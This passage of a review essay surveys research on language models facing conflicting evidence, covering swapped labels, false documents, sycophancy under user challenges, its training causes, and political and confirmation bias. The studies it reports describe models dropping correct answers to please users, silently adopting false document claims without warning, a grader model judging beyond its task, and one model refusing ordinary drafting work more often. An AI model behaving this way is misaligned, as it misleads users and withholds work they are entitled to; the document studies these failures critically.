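A short course of different training undid much of the damage. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Jerry Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-PaLM on 22 datasets after removing the instructions and replacing every label with an arbitrary number, word or string of letters. The model could solve these tasks only by working out the rule from the examples. None of the training data swapped one meaningful label for another.

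With swapped labels, the tuned models followed the examples 26.5 points more often at 8 billion parameters, 33.7 at 62 billion and 34.0 at 540 billion. This brought them back to or slightly above the level of the original PaLM, but on average they were still no better than chance at following the swapped rule. The models saw only four examples of each label in this study, compared with sixteen in the earlier one.

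Symbol tuning also let the 8-billion-parameter model slightly outperform the untuned 62-billion one on prompts with irrelevant labels. But tuning lowered the small model's score by 6 to 7 points on ordinary prompts with relevant labels, while the larger models gained a little. The small model seems to have learned to rely less on the meaning of labels in general. The larger ones could use a label's meaning when it helped and ignore it otherwise.

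### Can small models swap labels at all?

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight newer models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that none of them could follow swapped labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition. An answer counts toward this rate only if it matches both the true label and the swapped one. Those are always different, so even a model that followed the swapped labels perfectly would get zero.

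The accuracy figures are more informative. These are for film reviews, with eight examples in the prompt and answers scored by the normal meaning of the labels:

| Model | Normal labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction tuning | 91.9% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after instruction tuning | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 84.2% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.7% | 81.6% |
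| Gemma 3 12B | 93.1% | 63.0% |

The first Llama model followed the swapped labels on 63 percent of the reviews, up from 34 percent with four examples. It might therefore have followed them more often with 32 examples, the number used with PaLM in the first label-swapping study. Following swapped labels is clearly hard for small models, but saying they cannot do it is too strong.

Of the two Llama models, which have the same number of parameters, the one without instruction tuning followed swapped labels better, as with PaLM. Size made no consistent difference among the three Gemma models, all instruction-tuned. The mid-sized one relied most on the labels' usual meanings.

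### "Suppose that" and "here is a report that"

In all these tasks, the model should follow the prompt. If a user writes "suppose that π is 462", objecting that it isn't misses the point. But if the user pastes in a report which states that π is 462, the model should doubt the report, or at least mention the problem. A model that always follows the prompt would handle only the first kind of request well, and a model that always trusts its training would handle only the second. Whether a high score for "following the context" is good therefore depends on what the user wanted.

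Following a supposition can be hard because the model must set aside one fact while still using others. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) illustrate this in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* by asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The model has to ignore the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris.

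Researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking) on yes-or-no questions about causes. When the premise agreed with common knowledge, such as that heavy rain causes flooding, accuracy was between 90 and 100 percent. When the premise added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, accuracy was 60 to 75 percent. When it contradicted common knowledge, both models' accuracy fell to about 50 percent, no better than guessing. Training GPT-4o on 160 examples improved its accuracy a lot on new information but only slightly on contradictions.

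Some of the failures may be due to ambiguous questions. In one, the model must assume that excessive rain makes deserts expand, then say whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cactuses. The expected answer is yes, because more desert means more cactuses. But the premise doesn't rule out excessive rain killing cactuses, and the standard prompt encourages the model to extrapolate beyond the premise, so a careful person could answer no. The Eiffel Tower question has no such ambiguity, and a test made up of similar questions would be better evidence.

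Yamin and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on a made-up world of linked facts, to control everything the models knew. When they taught a model to handle suppositions only after its initial training, it learned the shortcut of repeating whatever the premise mentioned. Asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in, a model using this shortcut answers correctly if the premise moves Paris to Italy, but wrongly says Canada if the premise moves New York there. When the researchers mixed suppositions into the training from the beginning, accuracy approached 100 percent on both relevant and irrelevant premises. Since the models were otherwise alike, the improvement came from the timing of the training and didn't require a larger model.

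### How famous the fact is

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that studies of false documents seem to disagree because they create the conflict in different ways. In some, the model sees only a document and a question. In others, it first gives its own answer and then sees a document that contradicts that answer. In a third group, the prompt states which source to use. Jeripity Venkata tested five models in all three situations with questions such as who directed a film, each paired with a sentence that named the wrong person. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence.

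| Model | Sentence alone | After answering, obscure facts | After answering, famous facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |

When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five followed the false sentence every time. The instruction therefore changed the behaviour of Claude and GPT-5.5 by more than 90 points, far more than anything else in the experiment. This fits Stanovich's view that a reasoner can often set something aside but needs a reason to do so. These models could evidently answer from their own knowledge, but they almost never did when given only a false sentence and a question.

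Fame, measured by monthly views of the relevant Wikipedia page, mattered mostly when the model had already answered. This is partly reasonable, because a model should follow a document more readily when it hasn't learned the answer than when it has. Without any document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62 percent of the questions correctly and DeepSeek V3 only 40 percent, and the mistakes presumably included many of the obscure facts.

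But in another version, where the prompt only reminded the model of its earlier answer, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98 percent of the time, whether that answer had been right or wrong. Llama followed it on 83 percent of the questions it had answered wrong and 57 percent of those it had answered right.

The five models come from five developers, so the table can't show the effect of size. Larger models also learn more obscure facts in training, so they might answer correctly despite a false document more often simply because they have learned more of the correct answers. To isolate the effect of size, a researcher would have to compare models on facts that all of them have learned equally well.

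### How plausible the document is

Models more easily resist a false document when it is absurd. Some of the false sentences that Llama rejected when shown them alone were absurd, such as those naming an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Documents in older experiments also contained signs that they were false. Jeripity Venkata points to a 2021 study in which models ignored the document about 47 percent of the time. The passages had one name swapped, but the rest of the text still fitted the original name. In a later study with fluently written false passages, models followed the document about 96 percent of the time.

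In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first found out what each model believed, then wrote contradicting passages of varying plausibility. If a model believed that a boulder had made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, one passage might attribute them to the planet's gravity and another to a dance party.

Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89 percent when the passage agreed with it, 72 percent when the passage was absurd and 34 percent when the passage was plausible. Yet in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, the later GPT-5.5 followed a false sentence only 6 percent of the time under a similar instruction. The change of model might explain the difference, but so might the passages. A whole passage is more persuasive than a bare assertion, and Sun and colleagues took their plausible passages from datasets in which a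 question has more than one defensible answer, so GPT-5.2 wasn't necessarily adopting a false answer when it disobeyed the instruction.

The models also had trouble with the reverse instruction, to answer only from the passage. All six did worse when the passage contradicted their beliefs. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, about 31 points between passages that matched its beliefs and absurd ones. The other five models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters. GPT-5.2's larger gap may not be evidence of inverse scaling, because each model had its own set of questions, based on its own beliefs, and a model that scores higher on passages it agrees with can lose more points. The conflict mattered when the models had to draw an answer from the passage in their own words, as with the question about Paris and the tower, but hardly mattered when Sun and colleagues asked for a sentence copied straight from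 the passage.

Sun and colleagues also showed the models two passages that contradicted each other and expected them to report both answers. When the passages were plausible, OLMo 2 scored 43 points with 7 billion parameters and 61 with 13 billion, while Qwen2.5 scored 60 with 7 billion and 59 with 14 billion. GPT-5.2 scored 60, the same as the smaller Qwen model.

The same conflict can distort grading, which developers increasingly leave to models. In one case, GPT-4o was asked whether an answer matched the reference answer, which was that a toothache can be treated at home. The answer did match, but it also repeated a passage that recommended sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, although it had been asked only whether the answers matched. Across 50 such answers, GPT-4o agreed with a human grader less often than human graders agreed with each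 other (0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### Adopting a false claim without mentioning it

Often nobody tells the model which source to trust. For example, a user might paste in an article and ask for a leaflet based on it, unaware that the article is wrong. The model could reasonably write the leaflet, as long as it mentions the error.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, tested how often five models do so: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. They started with 150 exam questions in health, economics and psychology and kept the 86 that every model answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time, which excluded questions where a model was only guessing. They then had a model write a convincing document supporting a wrong answer.

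In the simplest version, the models were given the document and answered the question again with a short justification. They mostly switched to the document's answer on this set of questions. Across this set and two older ones, only about a third of the justifications mentioned any conflict. Luo and colleagues call the most common failure silent adoption, in which the model follows the document without indicating that anything is wrong. In flagged adoption, which was most visible in Gemini and Qwen, the model points out the conflict but follows the document anyway. Gemini and the two open-weight models, DeepSeek and Qwen, also noted the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in the justification, so a user who reads only the justification would miss many of those warnings.

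In more realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet, GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often, but when it did the task, it was less likely to mention the error. Only these two models became more cautious when the result was meant for an audience that would act on it.

Plausibility strongly affected all five models. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, even though they had shown that they knew the right answers. The models were therefore least likely to warn users about the errors users were least likely to catch. Luo and colleagues did not compare models of different sizes or generations within a family, so it remains open whether scale makes such warnings more common.

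## Model size and agreement with the user

Models often change a correct answer when a user says only "I don't think that's right", without even a false document to support the objection. This sycophancy is the reverse of myside bias, but it is also a failure to follow the evidence. A user's objection is some evidence, since people who object are sometimes right, but it is usually weak. Suppose a model is 95 percent sure of its answer, and an objection is three times as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right. The objection lowers the odds that the answer is right from 19 to 1 to about 6 to 1, so the model should keep its answer and be about 86 percent sure of it.

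When a user objects to a model's answers, the number of wrong answers the model corrects matters as much as the number of right answers it drops. For example, two models might each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. A user then objects to every answer, suggesting a wrong alternative to each right answer and the correct alternative to each wrong one.

| | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
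|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 82 |
| Model B | 16 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68 |

A usually accepts good suggestions and rejects bad ones, while B changes its answer a fifth of the time whether the user is right or not. B would get more answers right, 80 in all, if it ignored users altogether. Many tests of sycophancy would still rate the two models as equal, because they count only the right answers a model drops. A test that counted every change of answer would rate A as worse, with 34 changes against 20.

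### The early trend

Perez and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic's models a short biography of a user, including the user's beliefs, then had the user ask which of two positions the model supported. The questions came from politics, philosophy and research on language processing. Larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, agreed with the user more often, and training on human feedback did not reduce this agreement.

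Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on Google's PaLM models in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8 percent from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0 percent from 62 to 540 billion. Instruction tuning had a larger effect than either increase in size. The 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM repeated the user's opinion 26.0 percent more often than the PaLM model of the same size.

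These questions have no right answer, so agreeing with the user is not exactly a mistake. Wei and his co-authors acknowledge that a small model may fail to agree because it can't work out which option fits the biography. Agreement could therefore rise with model size partly because larger models understand the biographies better.

The second test used false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When no user gave an opinion, all the Flan-PaLM models except the smallest rejected these sums nearly every time. When a user who claimed to be a professor of mathematics agreed with a sum, models of every size tended to agree too, including the larger ones that had rejected such sums without a user's opinion.

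A remedy that required fairly little training worked for most of the models. The researchers turned 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, and added invented users who agreed or disagreed with the claims regardless of the truth. After training on these examples, the models repeated users' opinions 4.7 to 10.0 percent less often. All but the smallest model also rejected the false sums almost every time, although the training contained no arithmetic. The smallest model agreed with all of the false sums after training.

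The remedy depends on the model being able to identify whether a claim is true. Otherwise it can't learn to base its answer on the truth rather than the user's opinion. The researchers therefore removed every claim that a model misjudged on its own, but the smallest model may have got many of the remaining claims right by guessing. Size may help a model learn to disregard users' opinions, even if size alone doesn't make it do so.

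### One set of models, two trends

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model had answered correctly. They then challenged each answer in 17 ways. Eleven challenges were bare, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The other six also named a wrong option. The table shows how often the models dropped the right answer.

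| Model | Bare challenge | Challenge naming a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.7% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 5.3% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.6% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.2% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.3% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9% | 75.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.4% | 97.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 27.1% | 53.2% |

Blank and her co-authors treat the bare challenges as evidence that larger models are often more sycophantic, which holds for Qwen and Llama but not for OLMo. When the user names a wrong option, the largest model in every family gives way less often than the smallest, so the trend reverses for Qwen and Llama. One possible reason is that a bare challenge leaves the model to come up with another answer itself, and the smallest Qwen model may just repeat its first one.

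Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, measured the quantities in both columns of the invented example. They put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 models from four developers, first without a suggestion from the user and then with a right or wrong one. On average across topics, a wrong suggestion led the models to miss 20 percent of the questions they had first answered correctly, and a right one led them to correct 53 percent of their errors. The typical model therefore falls between A and B.

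Larger models abandoned fewer correct answers, and in most families they also accepted more correct suggestions. Both trends were strongest between 1 and 10 billion parameters and flattened after that. Larger models were no better at correcting an error when the user's suggestion was also wrong, so they still needed someone to suggest the correct answer.

Larger models may resist wrong suggestions partly because they know more. On geography questions, wrong suggestions overturned 11 percent of right answers to the easiest questions and 43 percent of right answers to the hardest. More questions are easy for a larger model, so it can keep more of its right answers without being any more independent of the user. The scoring also exaggerates some failures. The questions on which models gave way most often included what sort of creature a water moccasin is. A user might suggest "reptile", which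 is also correct, when the official answer was a more general or more specific label, such as "snake".

A model can also resist a misleading hint because it isn't capable enough to follow it. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tested models on 100 hard maths problems with misleading hints. GPT-3.5 never followed the hint, while GPT-5.1 followed it on 8 problems despite solving far more of them. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 followed the hint 24 to 32 percent of the time. The proposed explanation is that a model has to be fairly capable to construct a plausible route from its working to a wrong answer.

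Model family matters as well as size. *SyPS* (2026) measures how much a model's answers change with social cues in the prompt. Answers from the largest model tested, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, changed least, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters differed widely from one another.

### Pictures and authority

The most dramatic result for size comes from vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In *SycoPhantasy*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) asked six small ones to score how well portraits of fantasy characters matched their descriptions. Sycophancy fell from 22.3 percent in the smallest model, with 450 million parameters, to 6.0 percent in one with 7 billion, and its correlation with the logarithm of model size was −.96.

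This result has little to do with agreeing with users, because the prompts contained no user opinion. Shah and his co-authors call a high score sycophantic when the model's explanation mentions too few of the described features. The correlation also depends heavily on the smallest model. Without it, the correlation calculated from the published figures is −.71, which could easily be chance with only five models. The six models also differ in more than size, since each comes from a different developer.

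In *Towards a Psychoanalytic Perspective on VLM Behaviour*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that sycophancy rose with size in most of the vision-language models they tested, while deference to authority fell. They asked multiple-choice questions about objects in photographs. Each question stated a false colour, and none of the options was correct. If a model chose one, they repeated the question and asked whether it contained a mistake. They then asked again with an instruction not to be sycophantic.

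A model that denied the mistake both times showed what they call authority bias, meaning that it trusted whoever wrote the question. A model that denied it at first but admitted it after the instruction showed strong sycophancy, which did not rise steadily with size. Sycophancy rose with size only when they also counted a weaker kind, in which the model admitted the mistake both times but had still chosen an option.

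Weak sycophancy is hard to interpret because the question gave the model no way to answer "none of these". A larger model that is better at spotting the false colour will move from authority bias to weak sycophancy even if it is no more inclined to agree with the user. Better colour recognition could therefore explain both the rise in sycophancy and the fall in authority bias.

In Seo's study, accuracy differed by at most 2 points depending on whether the user claimed to be an expert in the subject, an expert in something else or not an expert. Attributing a wrong answer to an unnamed outside expert lowered accuracy by 16 points. Accuracy fell most, by 29 points to 28 percent, with the wording "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" But Seo and her co-authors point out that a model might reasonably read that as a request to state the group's answer.

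### Newer models

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no trend over time in how far language models' replies favoured the user's leaning. They sent the same opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. The messages covered 30 decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away, and each decision appeared twice, with the user leaning opposite ways. If general progress reduced sycophancy, newer models should have shown less of it.

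Sycophantic advice can still be informative. In an experiment with 1,500 people, a chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings made more similar choices if they talked to the chatbot than if they had no chatbot.

Progress was also uneven within Google's Gemini series. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) scored 8,830 responses from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most sycophantic. Without special instructions, the average score rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5. Across all conditions, the best Gemini 3.0 model scored 1.42, almost the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.43. The larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash in the 2.5 generation (1.94 against 1.71) but slightly less so in 3.0 (1.46 against 1.53).

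A short instruction to put the truth first and challenge false premises made far more difference than a new model generation. It lowered the average score across the eight models from 2.21 to 1.16, while a longer prescribed reasoning procedure lowered it only to 1.42. However, Keough's scores are not very reliable, because the main judge was one of the Gemini models under test, and the five people who checked a sample of its scores included Keough and three members of his family.

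### Where the agreement comes from

In preference training, raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred one. Raters who like being agreed with could therefore teach a model to agree. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examined 15,000 such comparisons and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But raters also preferred truthful answers. Optimising more strongly for predicted human preferences increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

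Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such training makes a model agree more with false claims. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer earns one reward and every correction earns another. Their result then becomes

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

where the reward gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and β is how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. Suppose β times the gap is 1. A model that agreed with a false claim 30 percent of the time will then agree 54 percent of the time, whereas one that agreed 1 percent of the time will rise only to 2.7 percent. A model that is sure of the facts therefore has much less to lose from biased raters. When rewards vary within each group, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can produce the same effect under strong training, even if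 corrections earn more on average.

Human raters' bias toward agreeable answers seems fairly small. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human preferences. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often the user was right. The margin was sometimes large, though. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in one dataset and −2.3 in another.

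They also found other sources of agreement. Training a small Llama model with an automated judge whose criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than training with criteria that suppressed those values. Putting a profile of the user before the question added 6.97 points across 14 models, with no training. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show in theory that a company could benefit from sycophancy without any reward for agreement, if users check surprising answers more often than expected ones.

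Blank's experiments suggest that preference data with no visible flattery can make a model sycophantic. OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, gave in to challenges that offered no argument 12 percent of the time after instruction tuning and 32 percent after preference training. In half of the preference data, Qwen3-32B wrote all the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B wrote all the rejected ones. Agreement with users was rare in the full dataset, and no more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones.

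Blank and her co-authors trained 15 versions of OLMo 3 with different pairs of models writing the training answers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the trained models' rates. When they swapped the original pair, so that the small Qwen model wrote the preferred answers, the trained model's sycophancy rate fell to 0.6 percent. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test also fell, from 56 to 39 percent, partly because many of its answers ran out of space.

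In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They ran three sycophancy tests on three open models, including OLMo 3, after each stage of training. Scores after instruction tuning were already at least 92 percent of those after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

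The type of challenge may explain much of the disagreement. When Blank's challenges named a wrong option, OLMo 3 gave way 97.5 percent of the time before preference training and 96.7 percent after it. The large increase appeared only with challenges that named no option. Yang's team used stated opinions and arguments for the user's view, which resemble the challenges that name an option. Their finding doesn't entirely rule out human preferences as a cause of agreement with the user, because much of the instruction-tuning data came from other companies' models, which had been through preference training.

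Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked further back in training, at 741 checkpoints from 30 models. They wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves, so that every checkpoint started from the same position, and then had a user disagree. Most models already gave way before post-training, which made some more likely to do so and others less likely. In OLMo 3, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 points soon after the developers added text containing instructions to the training data, well before preference training.

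Post-training determined which questions a model gave way on when it was given an opposing opinion. On a question about someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, the chance that a model called Hermes 3 would reverse its verdict rose from 12 to 94 percent with an opposing opinion. A model's version from the preference-training stage mostly predicted where the released version gave way, while a sibling built from the same original model predicted much less. Testing one model is therefore a poor way to find out where its sibling will give way, even if their average scores are similar.

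### Crediting size and crediting training

Larger models know more facts, which makes their right answers harder to overturn, at least up to about 10 billion parameters. They are also better at working out what the user thinks and at finding another answer when challenged, and both abilities can make them agree with the user more. Which effect is stronger depends on the test, so the early rise in agreement was real for the models that showed it but isn't a general rule.

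Training seems to matter more than size. Changing only which models wrote the preferred and rejected answers moved the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 from 0.6 percent to more than a third on bare challenges. Across a fiftyfold range of sizes, the Qwen3 models moved only from 0.6 to 13.6 percent. Size still influenced OLMo 3 indirectly, because developers often use a large model to write the good answers and a small one to write the bad ones, and OLMo 3 learned from the difference. Training here also includes the instruction data, some of which developers now add before post-training begins.

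None of these studies trained several sizes of one model on the same post-training data and measured both how often each size abandoned right answers and how often it corrected wrong ones. Without the second measurement, a developer could mistake a model that rarely changes its answers for one that judges well when to change them.

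## How models treat their own opinions and themselves

A test of myside bias sets one of the model's own opinions against evidence, rather than against a user's opinion as sycophancy tests do.

Suppose a researcher asks a model in many separate conversations whether banning phones in schools improves grades, and the model puts the chance at 80 percent on average. In new conversations, she shows it either a study that found an improvement or the same study with the result reversed. If the study deserves a likelihood ratio of 3, the model's odds of 4 to 1 should become 12 to 1 (92 percent) after the supporting version and 4 to 3 (57 percent) after the opposing one. A model that ends at 2 to 1 (67 percent) after the opposing version has given it a weight of 2 instead of 3. The comparison should use odds because even an unbiased model's percentage would move further after the opposing version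 (23 points) than after the supporting one (12 points).

Such a test needs a measured prior opinion, evidence of equal quality on both sides, and a prompt that doesn't tell the model to be neutral, since ability seems to help people mainly when they are told to be neutral. Most published studies meet only one or two of these conditions.

### Party cues and made-up words

Psychologists often induce motivated reasoning in people by reminding them of their political party. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four such studies on ten models without giving them a persona, such as a Republican voter. In one of the original studies, Americans read about a 2007 energy law. Those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation afterwards moved toward their party's position. Pate and colleagues gave the models the same texts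 and checked whether changes in wording affected the models' support for each policy as they had affected people's.

Pate and colleagues found that models mostly didn't rank the conditions as people did. The correlation between GPT-4o mini's rankings and people's was 0.53 on the energy law but −0.26 in a study about oil drilling and immigration, and no model matched people consistently. Seven of the ten models left so many questions unanswered that the researchers couldn't compare them with people on all four studies.

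The models may still have had myside bias. A reminder of party loyalty is unlikely to affect a model that has no party. The researchers also didn't measure each model's opinion of the policies beforehand, so a model could have favoured its own opinion in every condition and still produced very different results from the human participants.

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, seem to report the opposite. They tested nine models, one of them both with and without extended thinking, in conversations where facts arrive one at a time. In a simplified example, Kitylus normally have stripes and Atool is a Kitylu, so the model should answer "yes" when asked whether Atool has stripes. Then it learns that Atool is an exception and should switch to "no". The words are made up so that nothing the model learned in training can help or mislead it. Sadhu and colleagues measured confirmation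 bias as

gap = accuracy when a new fact supports the model's last "yes" − accuracy when a new fact defeats it

The gap was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task. The table shows the gap in percentage points for two kinds of task, one about general rules with exceptions and one about properties that members inherit from their category.

| Model | Rules with exceptions | Inherited properties |
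|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 | 36 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (the smallest Gemma) | 60 | 32 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8 | 18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 | 25 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |

Model size has no consistent effect on the gap. Among the Gemma models, the gap shrinks sharply from the smallest to the second smallest, then doesn't shrink further. The larger Llama model has a bigger gap than the smaller one on one task and a smaller gap on the other.

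It is also unclear how much of the gap is bias. After a supporting fact, the right answer is always "yes" again, so a program that said "yes" to everything would have a gap of 100 points. GPT-5.1 behaved almost like that program on rules with exceptions, where it answered correctly after only 3.5 percent of defeating facts. Applying an exception may also be harder than confirming a rule. A useful control would present all the facts at once in a new conversation, where the model has given no earlier answer. If it still said "yes", the problem would be its logic rather than a bias toward its earlier answer.

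Several models labelled a fact as weakening the conclusion but still kept the conclusion. GPT-5-mini labelled 95 percent of the defeating facts as weakening, yet gave the right verdict after only 20 percent of them. Sadhu and colleagues read this as a failure to act on something the model has worked out. But evidence can weaken a conclusion without overturning it, so a model that answers "weaker, but still yes" isn't necessarily contradicting itself. The results also depended on the order of the questions. One Gemma model had no gap when it gave its verdict first, but a 26-point gap when it first had to state the new fact's effect.

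Better evidence that models favour their own answers comes from *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). In this study, a model was more likely to keep its first answer when it could see that answer while making its final choice. The effect disappeared when the researchers said that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. The model then changed its answer 33 percent of the time with the answer visible and 31 percent with it hidden, so it wasn't just repeating whatever answer it was shown.

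The two 2026 studies don't contradict each other. Pate and colleagues tested whether cues about party loyalty influence models as they influence people. Sadhu and colleagues tested whether models revise answers they have just given on subjects they otherwise know nothing about. A model could ignore the cues and still keep its answer. Neither study measured how a model treats evidence against an opinion from its training.

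In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) asked four models for their opinions on 62 political statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2, then showed them an argument for or against each statement. All four models moved further, on average, when the argument went against their initial lean. Mistral's average opinion, for example, went from −0.30 to 0.46 after arguments for the statements and to −0.54 after arguments against them.

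Other things could explain this apparent reverse of myside bias. On a scale like this one, a model that already strongly disagrees has no room to disagree more, and even a fair reader moves further after unwelcome evidence. GPT-4 wrote the arguments, and nobody checked that the two sides were equally strong. A model might also treat an argument in the prompt as a sign of what the user wants to hear. *MillStone* (2025) describes a design that addresses this last problem, with arguments written by people and neutrally worded prompts.

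### Valid arguments for the other party

*Assessing Reliability and Political Bias In LLMs' Judgements* (Gubelmann and Karray, 2025) uses political arguments to test logic. In one, Nikki Haley is a Republican, Kamala Harris is a Democrat and every Republican is a superior politician to every Democrat, so Haley is superior to Harris. This argument is valid whatever one thinks of Haley. If the premise instead says that every Republican is a *taller* politician, the same conclusion no longer follows, and the argument is invalid. Swapping the parties and the names gives a matching pair of arguments, one valid and one invalid, that favour the left.

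The bias score is the number of mistakes that favour the right minus the number that favour the left, divided by the number of right-leaning arguments. Most models scored below zero on the English arguments, meaning that more of their mistakes favoured the left than the right.

Like the belief index, this score has a ceiling that falls as accuracy rises. With equal numbers of left- and right-leaning arguments, it can't be further from zero than twice the error rate. For GPT-4o, which judged 98 percent of the English arguments correctly, the limit is 4 percent. A fairer comparison asks what share of a model's mistakes favoured the left, which can be calculated from the published figures. These are for prompts with 32 solved examples:

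| Model | Accuracy | Bias score | Mistakes favouring the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63% | −7% | 55% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87% | −4% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | +3% | 45% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 86% | −4% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | −6% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 0% | too few to tell |

The larger Llama is less biased than the smaller one on the bias score, but its mistakes lean slightly further left. It therefore seems to have improved by making fewer mistakes.

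The political effect is small in every model. Adding an irrelevant sentence, "the sun rises every day", changed the verdicts more than switching the parties did. Some of the bias may not be political. In a version about chess and poker players, the models favoured the chess players by 7 percent, but this preference almost vanished when the prompt included 32 solved examples. The preference for Democrats persisted with the same number of examples, which suggests that it is more ingrained. The models showed no consistent lean on German-language arguments about Swiss politics.

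This is still a test of belief bias on political material, because the task was to judge the argument alone. The test assumed that the models lean left instead of measuring each model's opinion of the politicians.

### Do larger models have stronger opinions?

There is some evidence that larger models lean further left. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave a handful of open models the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German quiz that matches voters with parties. They placed each model on a line from the leftmost party in parliament to the rightmost. On average, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were 9 percent of the way from the centre to the left end, models with 32 billion were 14 percent of the way, and larger ones were 22 percent.

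However, a small model may look moderate only because its answers are inconsistent. If a model answered "yes", "no" or "neutral" at random, it would agree with every party about equally and appear near the centre. The trend could therefore mean that larger models hold the same opinions as smaller ones and express them more reliably.

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) covers 1.9 billion data points from 16 open models. The test sentences contained enough information to determine the right label, and only the name in them changed. For example, if a country's funding claims collapsed when its partners asked for proof, the right label is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria. Names still affected the models' answers. Politicians of the left and centre got more favourable labels than those of the right, and rich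 Western countries did better than poor countries. Larger models had a higher average bias score than smaller ones (0.105 against 0.076), while instruction tuning reduced the score.

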